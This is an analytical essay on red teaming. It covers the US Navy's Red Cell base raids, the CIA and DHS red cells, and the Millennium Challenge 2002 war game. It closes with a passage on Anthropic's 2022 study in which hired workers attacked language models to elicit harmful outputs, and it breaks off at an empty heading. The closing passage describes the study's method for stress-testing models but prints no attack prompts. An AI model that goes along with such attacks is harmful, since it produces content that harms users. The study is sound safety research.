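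In spring 1985, the Navy's Red Cell held a dress rehearsal at Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia. The team played a left-wing guerrilla group from an invented country called Victoria. Its members planted dummy explosives on a ship at the pier, "destroyed" several aircraft at a nearby airfield and attacked a convenience store on the base. In the final exercise, they took hostage the base commander and two FBI agents who were playing Victoria's defence minister and his wife. The team filmed every operation.

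In June the team went to the submarine base at New London, Connecticut. Some members first took a small boat with a Soviet flag close enough to the base to photograph its dry docks. During the attack, the team reached the headquarters, the hospital and the communications centre, and planted mock charges in the control room of a submarine. In September, while President Reagan was on holiday in California, the team got into the naval station at Point Mugu and left a stolen weapons carrier loaded with dummy bombs next to Air Force One.

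At New London, Marcinko got into an altercation with the base commander during the debriefing, and the commander sent Lyons a letter of complaint. Marcinko told SOFREP, a military news website, that Red Cell became a victim of its own success because the Navy had asked for a test of its bases but was not prepared to learn how badly they would do. A senior Navy official, however, told People magazine in 1992 that the general view of the unit had been favourable.

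During the March 1986 exercise at the Seal Beach weapons station in California, members of the team went to the home of Ronald Sheridan, a civilian security officer there, at three in the morning and drove him to a motel. Sheridan alleged that they took him at gunpoint, beat him and held him for about 28 hours, and he and his wife sued the government for more than $6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Sues U.S., Says He Was Beaten, Kidnaped in Exercise* (1987). In the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Weapons Base Guard, Wife Recall 30 Hours of Terror*, he explained that he had known about the exercise, but nobody had told him he would be a hostage. The Navy eventually paid him about $65,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

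This is the best documented of the raids, because there was a lawsuit and reporters interviewed the Sheridans. Much of the rest comes from Marcinko, whose autobiography, *Rogue Warrior* (1992, with John Weisman), is a main source for the attacks at Norfolk, New London and Point Mugu. By the time it appeared, a court had convicted him of misappropriating funds. He blamed the case on superior officers whom his raids had embarrassed, so he had a motive to make the raids sound as embarrassing as possible. He later wrote a series of novels with himself as the hero.

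Marcinko probably did not make up the raids, since too many people took part in them. The details deserve more caution, and so does the impression that the team could get in anywhere. The familiar accounts list the places Red Cell reached, but not how many attempts the guards stopped. If the team reached five buildings at New London, the base had a problem, but a smaller one if the team had tried twenty buildings than if it had tried only those five.

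### What a successful raid shows

After a raid like these, a commander knows whether one base stopped one kind of attack by one team. Marcinko told SOFREP that the raids tested how a base would react to terrorists more realistically than a simple drill. That is plausible, because guards in a drill usually know what is coming and what to do. A red cell exercise can show that guards wave through anyone in the right sort of vehicle, which they would be unlikely to do in a drill.

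Red Cell's successes were harder to interpret than its failures, because few terrorists are as capable as former members of SEAL Team Six. A base commander could feel fairly safe if Red Cell failed to get in, but if it succeeded, the commander still had to ask whether a less capable group could have done the same. Some of the successes apparently needed little training. Almost anyone can take a boat past a dock with a camera, and that should worry a commander more than a feat only a SEAL could perform.

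A raid can also succeed for reasons that exist only in the exercise. At Sheridan's house, one of the team showed a badge and said the raid was part of the exercise. Sheridan's wife, who knew nothing about it, came out and pointed a handgun at the men, and Sheridan persuaded her to lower it. With real kidnappers, he might have resisted and she might have fired. The team showed that a security officer is easy to reach at home, which is worth knowing, but going to his door was enough to show that, and nothing that happened afterwards in the motel added to the test.

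Red Cell mostly used methods that security officers in 1985 already knew. Terrorists had been planting bombs and taking hostages for years, and the base commanders presumably had plans for both. The raids showed where those plans failed. In the Dutch matrix this is a known-unknown, because the way to find the failures was obvious. The weapons carrier at Point Mugu is perhaps the closest to a new method, because a guard looking for intruders may pay no attention to the base's own equipment. The Navy had asked the team to demonstrate that its bases were vulnerable, and familiar methods served that purpose as well as new ones, or perhaps better, because a commander has less excuse for failing to stop an attack he should have expected.

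The Navy kept staging attacks after Seal Beach, but with more care. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Creeping Up* reported that when the Navy prepared to send mock invaders to its West Coast bases, a spokesman promised "a completely different scenario" in which safety was paramount. By 2004 the Navy also wanted to predict terrorist tactics. According to StrategyPage (2004), a twelve-person Navy group called Deep Blue, which had started out supplying anti-terrorist technology to the fleet, was to do this by combining intelligence reports with the experience of special forces personnel. This was closer to the work the CIA had given its own Red Cell three years earlier.

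### The CIA Red Cell

Around midnight on 12 September 2001, CIA Director George Tenet called two senior colleagues to his office. The White House was sure that more attacks were coming, and Tenet wanted a group of contrarians who would question what the intelligence agencies believed. He told them the group should "tell me things others don't" and make senior officials uncomfortable. Jami Miscik, then the CIA's deputy director of intelligence, set it up the next morning with two analysts. Tenet chose the name Red Cell because he thought it sounded alluring and conspiratorial. These details come from the blog Isegoria's account of the unit's early years.

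The first members included junior and senior CIA analysts, a case officer and an analyst from the National Security Agency. None was an expert on terrorism, and only one specialised in the Middle East. Miscik wanted creative people who could put the existing reports together differently. The members wrote three-page memos with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave", in which they speculated about what Osama bin Laden might be thinking.

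There had been little work of this kind before the attacks. According to a review by the CIA's inspector general, the analysis group in the agency's Counterterrorism Center had produced only one piece of alternative analysis by then, and its analysts said they "did not have the luxury" of doing more. Most analysts spend their time on what the agency calls mainline analysis, which describes the situation in a country or estimates how likely an event is. The Red Cell had no such duties, and some colleagues later admitted they had been jealous.

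Of the Defense Science Board's three roles, the CIA Red Cell mainly played devil's advocate. When its members wrote in bin Laden's voice, they also acted as a surrogate adversary, though only on paper. Paul Frandano, who co-directed the unit for its first four years, said that Tenet had told it to annoy senior analysts, and that it was not doing its job if it didn't. Annoyance is a poor measure of quality, since a careless memo can annoy an expert at least as much as a perceptive memo can.

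Philip Mudd, then deputy director for analysis in the Counterterrorism Center, had a more practical complaint. He did not object to what the Red Cell wrote, but he would always ask, "So what exactly do you want me to do with this?" Intelligence managers had raised the same problem in 1974, when the CIA considered appointing a permanent devil's advocate after failing to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of the previous October. One official asked whether the agency should tell policymakers to worry about the advocate's position even if it had no reason to think the position was correct. The museum's director would have the same trouble with a memo on the psychology of art thieves, which might be true but would be less useful than a note about the lock on the basement store.

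Carmen Medina, a senior analyst, thought the early Red Cell was "way too masculine and way too white" and must have missed perspectives from the developing world. Her criticism resembles de Valk's advice about mixed teams, and neither is backed by a test. Several commenters on Isegoria dismissed Medina's criticism. One argued that almost anybody raised and schooled in the West shares the same basic assumptions, so the unit needed people who remembered how anti-Western families think, and the CIA would never hire them. If that commenter is right, a unit made up of people with security clearances will always have this blind spot, regardless of its members' sex or race.

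The unit soon expanded its work from terrorism to most regions and topics. Teaching notes for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* mention two of its publicly available memos, both from early 2010. One was about keeping West European countries committed to the war in Afghanistan, and the other was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. In both, the unit questioned an assumption that American officials might have made, but neither memo was about a method of attack. The CIA still had its Red Cell twenty years after Tenet founded it, so successive directors must have found it useful, though finding new attack methods may have become a small part of its work.

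### A day at the Analytic Red Cell

The Department of Homeland Security's Analytic Red Cell did ask its participants to come up with attacks. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog post about a June 2004 Washington Post article, describes how the office brought together about twenty people for a day in leased rooms in the Washington area. Participants had included futurists, philosophers, software programmers, a pop musician and a thriller writer. They split into small groups, each with its own question. One group might consider how terrorists would target a forthcoming summit of world leaders, and another why terrorists had not attacked the United States again since 2001.

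The thriller writer was Brad Meltzer, who described a session to The New Republic. He sat in a conference room in Virginia, with whiteboards and croissants, alongside a chemist, a psychologist, a Secret Service officer and some people from the intelligence agencies. The organisers gave the group a target and asked how its members would attack it. Meltzer offered the craziest idea he could think of. The Secret Service officer then moved the attack to a place with an actual security flaw, and the chemist explained why the proposed substance would not work. (Isegoria's author took Meltzer to be talking about the CIA's Red Cell, so the shared name has confused people who write about these units too.)

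Unlike the football hooligan in the Amsterdam experiments, Meltzer worked only in a conference room, and his group could check its ideas only against what the chemist and the officer knew. As a second check, the Department of Homeland Security later sent the reports to intelligence analysts, who compared them with actual threats. Most of the reports carried a note saying that they were alternative assessments meant to provoke thought and discussion.

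One of these reports, *How Terrorists Might Exploit a Hurricane*, became public. The Analytic Red Cell produced it in September 2004 at the department's request. William Arkin published it on his Washington Post blog a year later, shortly after Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans, and the computer scientist David Farber (2005), in *DHS Report*, forwarded Arkin's comments to a mailing list. By Arkin's count, the paper involved 35 experts and took four pages to reach a conclusion that began, "Terrorists are unlikely to exploit a hurricane." The paper added that a group such as al-Qaida, if it already had an attack planned in the region or elsewhere in the country, might conceivably time it to coincide with the storm.

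Arkin called the analysis inane and suggested that the department had restricted the paper to hide this. His mockery is a little unfair, because the group was answering a question and "unlikely" may well have been the right answer. Inventing a terrifying plan would have deserved more mockery. But the paper was not much help in finding unknown threats. Security Debrief's *Terrorists Could Exploit Hurricane in U.S., Report Warns* summarises a departmental red cell report on the same subject, which warned that extremists might disrupt evacuations, attack computers or watch the emergency services to plan a later attack. An emergency planner could easily have listed these threats without a novelist's help.

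In *Terrorists and Hurricanes*, Bruce Schneier (2005) classed the paper under "movie-plot threats", his term for dramatic, very specific attacks that people fear because they resemble films. One of his readers objected that the group had concentrated on fantastic scenarios and missed the weak flood defences around New Orleans, where the storm then caused a disaster. The department had asked about terrorists, so the group's 35 members had no particular reason to inspect levees. De Valk and Goldbach wanted red teams to choose their own questions to avoid this sort of problem.

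### Schneier's objection

Schneier, a security technologist, made his case at greater length after the department invited science fiction writers to spend a day imagining attacks on the United States. That event was separate from the Analytic Red Cell, but his argument applies to both. Schneier (2009) argues in *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* that the official commission on the 2001 attacks was wrong to blame a "failure of imagination". He blames the attackers' luck and the FBI, which neither coordinated centrally nor gave its local offices control, and more imagination would not have corrected either problem.

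Schneier then argues that such sessions do harm. People asked to list threats think of the serious ones first. When pressed for more, they move on to improbable ones, which science fiction writers make vivid. We tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so the latest and most colourful ideas seem more probable than they are. He also expects a long list, say of 137 risks, to raise people's estimate of the total danger, even if they can see that 137 is absurd.

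Schneier takes some of this from Magne Jørgensen, who ran four experiments on software engineers and concluded that more risk analysis can make them more optimistic about their projects. Schneier expects the reverse in counter-terrorism. He says engineers finish with manageable risks and feel in control, whereas people who imagine terrorist attacks finish with outlandish ones and feel helpless. He may be right, but his explanation predicts opposite effects in the two fields, so it needs evidence from both, and he has evidence only from software.

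Schneier's claim about 2001 has better support. Bentley Nettles (2010), whose thesis *The President Has No Clothes* argues for more red teaming, accepts that the intelligence services had envisioned planes being used as weapons and failed to act. Michael Scheuer, who once ran the CIA's bin Laden unit, wrote that officers had spent most of a decade gathering intelligence that would have shown what was coming, if leaders had used it fully. This supports Schneier less directly, because it concerns the scale of the danger rather than the method of attack. Even a successful red team could be ignored. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teaming, described a group of six or seven experts, formed in 1995, who consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past airport screeners. They reported this to the Federal Aviation Administration, which did little to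 make the airlines improve.

Novelists had also imagined crashing planes into buildings before 9/11. In a 2016 Roll Call column, *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11*, Matt Lewis points out that Tom Clancy had a pilot fly into the US Capitol in a 1994 novel, and that Stephen King ended a 1982 book with a jet hitting a skyscraper. Lewis takes this as evidence that the government should listen to novelists. It supports Schneier at least as well, since Clancy's novel was widely available and the idea still did not affect security. Nobody keeps a record of the many attacks that novelists imagined and that never happened.

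### The case for imagining attacks

Defenders of these programmes argue that little is known about new enemies. During the Cold War, American analysts could count Soviet missiles and see where they pointed, but small terrorist groups have little equipment that analysts can observe. Jon Nowick, who directed the department's red team programme, said, "We paint a picture where there are no dots to connect." Robert Hutchings of the National Intelligence Council, a government advisory group, compared the problem to predicting a butterfly from a caterpillar, which he thought took a leap of imagination. *What is Preventing Homeland Security?*, a paper in the journal Homeland Security Affairs, lists "the fear of imagination" as one of three fears that hold back efforts to prevent terrorism.

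Marisa Katz, who wrote the New Republic article, replies that the fewer facts people have, the more likely their imagination is to mislead them. Several specialists agreed. Marc Sageman, who studies terrorist networks, turned down invitations to red team exercises because he thought the participants had overactive imaginations. Steve Simon, a former National Security Council official, compared the exercises to inkblot tests, in which people project their own fears onto a shape. People in a well-organised exercise will also tend to imagine well-organised attackers, but real attackers may not be. Fawaz Gerges interviewed convicted terrorists, and one who had played a principal role in the assassination of Egypt's President Sadat called it so amateurish that its success was a miracle.

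These criticisms are strong against predictions of what terrorists will do but weaker against lists of what they could do, because defenders can often check such a list without knowing anything about terrorists. If a novelist suggests that an intruder could reach a building's air supply from the street, somebody can inspect the building. A guess about what bin Laden was thinking could not be checked that way. So imagined attacks may be a good way to decide where defenders should inspect their own security, even if they are a bad guide to the enemy.

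Schneier accepts that scenario brainstorming is not useless in counter-terrorism and can lead to new insights, but he worries about over-reliance on it. In *Science Fiction Writers Helping Imagine Future Threats*, Schneier (2009) asks only that people who know the science and technology stay in charge. Meltzer's chemist and Secret Service officer partly met this condition, because they could reject ideas that would not work, which removes one kind of false alarm. They could do less about Schneier's other worry, that a workable but very improbable attack will frighten officials into spending money on it, and De Valk's 1-or-0 test has the same limitation.

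A reader of Schneier's blog made the sensible proposal that someone go through the imagined threats afterwards, work out which measures would help against most of them, and spend the money on those. Rick Rescorla's story shows how this might work. He was head of security for the bank Morgan Stanley at the World Trade Center, and partly through research for a novel he came to expect an air attack on the towers, probably by a cargo plane. He prepared for it, and died on 11 September while helping to lead people to safety. The hijackers used passenger jets, but his preparations did not depend on predicting the right aircraft, because people inside the building had to get out in either case.

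In *Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box*, a thesis on threats from new technologies, Andrew Fox (2018) makes ranking part of the exercise. Fox wants science fiction writers on the team because they are used to thinking about future technology and conflict together. The team brainstorms short outlines of attacks, criticises them as a red team would and ranks them. It then develops only a "deadly dozen" in detail and ranks those again. Officials would receive a list of 12 rather than 137. The final order still depends on the team's judgment of events that have never happened, so vivid ideas could still rank highest.

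### Whether any scenario came true

A record of the scenarios would make the dispute easier to settle. It would include each scenario's date, whether the idea was already on an official list, whether specialists found it workable, and what anyone did about it. A scenario would count in the programme's favour if terrorists later tried something similar, or if it led someone to find and repair a real weakness. Repairs are the better measure because attacks are rare, and if the government blocks a method and nobody then uses it, we cannot tell whether terrorists gave up on it or had never thought of it.

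The record would have to include the failures. Suppose the Analytic Red Cell had written 500 scenarios and 5 of them later resembled real plots. Those 5 would look impressive in a newspaper article, but if the department's own analysts had done equally well with 500 scenarios of their own in the same period, the novelists would have added nothing except perhaps some different plots.

No such record appears to be public. The hurricane paper's main judgment, that an attack was unlikely, fits what happened during Katrina, but almost anyone would have judged the same. WaterISAC, a security information service for water companies, lists the paper in a part of its library open only to American utilities, so it was passed on to people who might use it. Whether a utility changed anything as a result is unknown. According to Roll Call, the novelist Brad Thor, who took part in the programme, called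 it the most forward-thinking he had ever seen the government set up. He was praising its ambition, and gave no example of a threat it had found.

Secrecy explains part of the gap. Members of SIGMA, a group of science fiction writers who advise the government, are not allowed to discuss that work, according to ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008). One idea they made public was a field over all of Iraq in which only American explosives would work. This was a technology they wished for rather than a threat. As with the Dutch experiments, though, the department could have published totals. Its analysts were already comparing each report with actual threats, so they could have kept count.

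Outsiders cite one success by the CIA's Red Cell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* teaching notes list the unit's alternative analyses before the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden as an example of successful red teaming. But the raid was an American operation, and its planners needed someone to challenge their reasoning. The example is evidence that the unit could be a useful devil's advocate, but little evidence that it could find an attack method the defenders had missed.

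CJTF-7, a military staff in Iraq, also had a Red Cell. Its *Future Al-Qaida and Zarqawi Network Operations in Iraq* (February 2004) predicted that al-Qaida and the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi would try to disrupt the political transition, undermine any new Iraqi government and destabilise the country on a large scale. They did all of these things in the following years. But both groups were already at war with the coalition, and the prediction was about their aims, so an officer who read it would still have had to work out how the next attack might come.

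## Strategic red teaming: the Millennium Challenge war game of 2002

In strategic red teaming, a team plays a whole adversary against a plan or a way of fighting, so that commanders can learn before a war how an intelligent enemy might wreck their campaign. The best-known example is Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game that ran from 24 July to 15 August that year and cost about $250 million. On the fourth day, the team playing the enemy sank an American carrier group in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and continued the game, and people have argued about that decision ever since.

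### Three levels of military red teaming

Eighteen months before the game, John Sandoz (2001) described three levels of military red teaming in *Red Teaming: A Means to Military Transformation*. At the level of strategic context, a red team invents difficult scenarios and enemy strategies to challenge the armed forces' ideas about future wars. At the level of operational concepts, it looks for ways to defeat a proposed method of conducting a campaign. At the level of the single experiment, it plays the opposing force. Sandoz calls the division somewhat arbitrary, but at every level he wants an adversary who adapts rather than follows a script.

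He had led the red team in the first experiment run by Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that developed ways for the American services to fight together. In 1999 and 2000, a Blue team practised finding and destroying the mobile missile launchers that an enemy might have in 2015. As Blue improved, Red began to fire its missiles in salvos and hide more of its preparations in towns, and Blue then had to counter these tactics.

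The organisers restricted Red in several ways. For example, it could not use its air defences aggressively, because this would have made it harder to study how Blue managed its sensors. Red's operators still thought of methods that the rules kept out of the trials, such as disposable launchers and electronic decoys, and Sandoz listed them as material for later experiments.

### The concept and the two sides

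Congress had ordered Joint Forces Command to hold an experiment with both live troops and computer simulation. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the purpose was to assess whether a task force could carry out "Rapid Decisive Operations" within the decade. In a press briefing a month after the game, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Major General Dean Cash, who directed work on the concept, said it arose because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the armed forces to do in weeks what used to take them months.

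Two ideas were supposed to make this possible. In "effects-based operations", commanders combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure, and choose each action for its effect on the enemy. "Operational net assessment" pooled intelligence about the enemy's whole society so that a staff could predict how the enemy would react. Cash admitted that his organisation had oversold it as a way to know and see everything.

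The game was set in 2007. More than 13,500 people took part, at nine sites with live forces and 17 with simulations, and the organisers linked 42 simulation programs. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes a Blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and a Red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general. Van Riper played a rogue general who held the south of a Gulf country with a weak central government. Blue had to secure the shipping lanes, eliminate Red's weapons of mass destruction and end its bid to dominate the region. Red wanted to keep its regime in power and reduce the American presence.

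Van Riper already distrusted Joint Forces Command's war games. When he played the enemy in one the year before, the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. The Blue commander had never known where they were, but the controllers assumed that future sensors would have found them. The command then reported to Congress that the game had supported its concepts. Van Riper complained and was promised that the next game would be honest and allow free play. Shortly before Millennium Challenge, General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, told the press that Red had "the ability to win here".

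### The attack of 27 July

Van Riper explained his decisions in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which he wrote three days before the game ended. Blue had sent a formal warning that American forces would use all necessary means to stop certain actions by Red. In a second document, Blue made eight demands and set a deadline of 27 July, which was when Van Riper expected Blue to attack. He had tried twice to open talks, without success. He also knew that the real American government had recently announced a policy of striking threats before they materialised.

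On 26 July Van Riper rehearsed an air attack over land, with about two-thirds of the aircraft he meant to use, and saw no reaction. Early the next morning a second group of American amphibious ships came through the strait into the Gulf. He concluded that he had "no option except to strike Blue first".

Blue could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and signaled aircraft with flashing lights from the control towers. Red then fired missiles from land-based launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives headed for the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system American warships use to track and intercept missiles. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, while the security news site OODA Loop relays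 a count of 16. According to Van Riper, the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

Blue had some warning. An intelligence summary from 15 July noted that Red seemed to be training for an attack in which missiles from ships and aircraft would reach an important American ship at almost the same time. Blue's database also described Red's habit of avoiding electronic communications. In the Dutch matrix this was an unknown-known, because the facts were in Blue's files but nobody had found the pattern in them. Cash, who could see both sides, watched Red prepare and wondered why Blue's staff did not notice. He said that Bell himself had sensed what was coming, partly from talking to other commanders. Operational net assessment was supposed to give the staff this kind of warning, and it had failed.

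### Restoring the fleet

Retired General Gary Luck, who led the controllers, telephoned Kernan with the news. It was embarrassing and also a practical problem. Real troops were waiting at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off the coast of San Diego to practise a landing by force, and Kernan had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours. The landing made no sense with the fleet sunk in the Gulf, so he told the controllers to refloat the ships.

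The controllers ruled that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reported that they had reached this figure by working backwards from the smallest number of ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare had estimated much higher losses. The organisers then discovered that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer recalculated without any hits from those missiles, the estimate fell by only one ship.

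Suppose the museum has hired removal vans for one afternoon to rehearse its move across the city, and the team playing the criminals carries out a simulated theft of the collection in the first hour. The director could still sensibly send the vans along the route to see how long the loading takes, but the rehearsal would provide no evidence that the route was safe.

### The limits on Red

Some limits on Red existed before the attack, and the controllers added others afterwards. The table lists the main limits, with the reasons that Van Riper and Kernan reported.

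| Limit on Red | Reason | What the game could no longer test |
|---|---|---|
| No mines or attacks on ships before the official start | Blue could not adjust its orders in that period | Whether Blue's forces could reach the Gulf unharmed |
| No major attacks at night, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the game around the clock | Night attacks |
| No shooting down of a transport aircraft on 27 July | The computer handling Blue's deployment could not stop or change its run | Whether losses in transit would delay Blue |
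| No chemical weapons | They did not suit the Red commander's character, and real troops could not wait for a landing area to clear | How Blue would cope with contaminated ground |
| No firing on the aircraft that carried the landing force | The live landing had to go ahead | Whether the aircraft would survive |
| Surrender on two of the four disputed islands | Blue could not assemble enough force to attack all four | Whether Blue could take them |

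The controllers changed the rules for the night shift on 28 July and again on 29 July. By then, only Blue could start a fight on land at night. On 29 July the exercise director also began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. One message told Red's air defence units to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If Blue failed to destroy them, the controllers would turn them off.

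The organisers also disagreed with Van Riper about the character he was playing. Cash said chemical weapons made no sense for the man his organisation had invented. Van Riper replied in his report that the profile he had received clearly included a willingness to use them if Blue invaded the mainland. Kernan told Van Riper that a real enemy would never have done what he did.

Van Riper told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders, and six days into the game he gave up command and became an adviser. Blue then searched for the general Van Riper had been playing, but could not find him in the simulation. From 5 August the controllers gave Blue his location each day, until Blue's special forces attacked on 9 August and the general died as planned.

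Blue also had weapons that did not exist yet. Red could use only what a country of its kind might plausibly own in 2007, while Blue had an airborne laser. Blue also fired 67 more interceptor missiles than the navy would have had, even if the first delivery had come a year early. Van Riper warned against drawing conclusions from Blue's success against his missiles.

### Was the game fixed?

Van Riper called the exercise "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove", and much of the evidence supports him. Joint Forces Command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted" and that the script had ensured a Blue victory. The Defense Science Board called the game "more demonstration than experiment".

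Kernan denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance. He argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. He also said Van Riper had not known about many of the practical constraints because he had chosen to see only Red's side. Kernan regretted using the words "free play", since every exercise has limits of time, space and equipment.

His other defence was that the simulation had given Red an easy target. The real ships had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the simulation moved Blue's virtual ships to match. This put the fleet in full view of Red's shore, when the navy would normally have kept it over the horizon, where its defences would have had more time to work. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' automatic defences because they had started to fire at civilian ships and aircraft. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) goes further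 than Kernan and argues that Van Riper almost certainly took advantage of the artificial starting conditions and cared more about winning than about the purpose of the game.

These faults could explain much of the damage. The naval officer's recalculation does not settle whether they did, because he removed only the missiles launched from aircraft and left the ships where they were. But as a reporter pointed out at the briefing, the navy wanted to be able to fight in crowded coastal waters. A fleet there would have civilian traffic around it and less warning of an attack. Cash did not accept that the game had been a fair test of that ability, but he still asked why Blue's staff had not seen the attack coming.

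If the simulation put the ships in the wrong place, the controllers had a good reason to cancel the result and start again, but this does not explain the orders they gave Red afterwards. The timetable explains some of those orders, such as the ban on firing at the landing force, but not the order for Red's troops to surrender on two islands. The controllers could have let Blue's attack on the islands fail and recorded that Blue lacked the forces.

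Kernan's conclusions are the best evidence against deliberate fraud. Before the game, he said he expected some of the things under test to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. Afterwards, he put forward only two of the four main concepts and said that effects-based operations and operational net assessment were not ready. He is unlikely to have done this if he only wanted to confirm his concepts. But according to Zenko, senior officials claimed in press conferences that all eleven of the game's major concepts had been validated, which is hard to reconcile with Kernan's caution.

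The organisers had promised both an enemy who could win and a live landing on a fixed timetable. It seems most likely that when these conflicted, they kept to the timetable and then found it hard to admit how little anyone could learn from the rest of the game about fighting a real enemy.

They could still learn about Blue's own organisation. In one raid, for example, Kernan wanted to know whether the Blue commander could absorb new intelligence and plan quickly, and cared little whether the raid succeeded. A scripted enemy is good enough for that. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who led the air component, also reported that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. A scripted enemy is not good enough to support that claim. If the aircraft did so after Red received its orders to switch on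 its radars and absorb the strikes, the result is poor evidence of what they could do in a war.

Cash thought that Van Riper had confused an opposing force with a red team. In his view, an opposing force fights Blue, whereas a red team helps the developers attack their own concept from the day they begin writing it. Sandoz counts both as red teaming but puts them at different levels, which helps to explain the quarrel. Van Riper's job was to play the opposing force in one experiment, and he used it to attack the concept of Rapid Decisive Operations. By July 2002 the command had already spent two years and most of the money, so it was late to learn that the concept might be wrong. Its representatives later told the Defense Science Board that red teams should start earlier, before people had staked their egos and careers on an idea.

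### What became of the surprise

If the exercise had been a search for unknown threats, the attack of 27 July would have been its output. The searchers would have split the attack into separate methods and asked whether each would work. For example, they would have asked whether a commercial ship can carry missile launchers unnoticed, and how many missiles Aegis can handle at once and from how many directions. Some of the methods were not new, since al-Qaida had badly damaged an American destroyer with a boat full of explosives in 2000, but the combination was new enough that Blue's staff had not prepared for it.

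The searchers would also have needed to know whether the attack worked only because of faults in the simulation. They could have tested this by rerunning the attack with the fleet over the horizon and its defences switched on. Kernan himself praised simulation because players can stop, go back and repeat an event until they have the data they need. Yet when a reporter asked him a month after the game how worried he was that cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, he said he had not had an opportunity to assess what had happened. About 200 people were analysing the results, but mainly to learn about the command's own concepts.

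The limits on Red also raised the miss rate. When controllers forbid a kind of attack, the game cannot show whether it would work, and a commander who reads the results may not realise that nobody tried it. This can happen even when every rule has a good reason. A ban on chemical weapons may be unavoidable when real troops have to land on the same ground, but a real enemy does not have to obey it. Sandoz's list of unused ideas is an easy way to reduce the damage, because someone can test them later in a simulation or on paper.

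Some participants did learn from the attack. Bell said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy" and called it a disaster from which everyone had learned a great lesson. Bell became one of the army's strongest supporters of red teaming, and estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. According to the website Just Security, a later head of Joint Forces Command wanted to "disavow the term" effects-based operations.

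Van Riper's own report contains much of what a list like Sandoz's would have needed, including attacks that he requested and the controllers refused. He gave six copies to senior officers at the command and never received a reply. In 2013, the journalist Nate Jones asked the Pentagon to declassify the report. He received it eleven years later, with parts blacked out, as he recounts in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*.

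## Carrying the practice over to AI: Anthropic's 2022 study of people attacking language models

The AI company Anthropic paid 324 people to attack its language models, programs that write text in reply to whatever a user types. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described the exercise in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. Unlike Van Riper in the Gulf war game, the attackers had hardly any rules and could choose their own subjects and tactics. Anthropic wanted them to discover harmful outputs as well as help to measure and reduce them, which makes the study an early attempt to search for unknown threats in AI.

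### The attackers and the models

Most of the attackers (307) came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest came from the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic did not know what expertise the attackers had. It told them to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to say offensive and harmful things, and gave them a short list of example topics. It also asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. It deliberately did not define "harmful".

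Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. The attacker first wrote a short description of their plan. After each message, the model gave two replies and the attacker picked the more harmful one. This gave the attacker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply, and Anthropic used the choices as training data. At the end, the attacker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

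Anthropic assigned the attackers at random to one of twelve models, without telling them which. The models came in three sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Each size came in four types.

| Type of model | How it worked | Attacks at 2.7 billion parameters | At 13 billion | At 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A general language model, with one sample conversation to make it answer like an assistant | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
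| Prompted | The same, with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | A prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a scoring model picked the two least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Anthropic trained a prompted model to write replies that the scoring model rated highly | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

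The scoring model was trained on the attackers' choices between pairs of replies. Anthropic needed many such pairs, so nearly half of all the attacks were on the largest prompted model.

The attackers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. They found the rejection sampling models hardest to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues thought these models often stayed harmless by being evasive. The study's best-known result, that models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, is weaker than it looks. The trend appeared only in the scoring model's ratings, and Anthropic had trained the reinforcement learning models to get high ratings from that same scoring model. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

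The attackers' ratings were not very reliable either. Three reviewers re-rated the attacks in each of 1,000 transcripts. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among the three reviewers alone, without the original attacker, it was 0.55. If the reviewers had rated every attack, the success rate might have been quite different from 35%.

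### The harms nobody had listed

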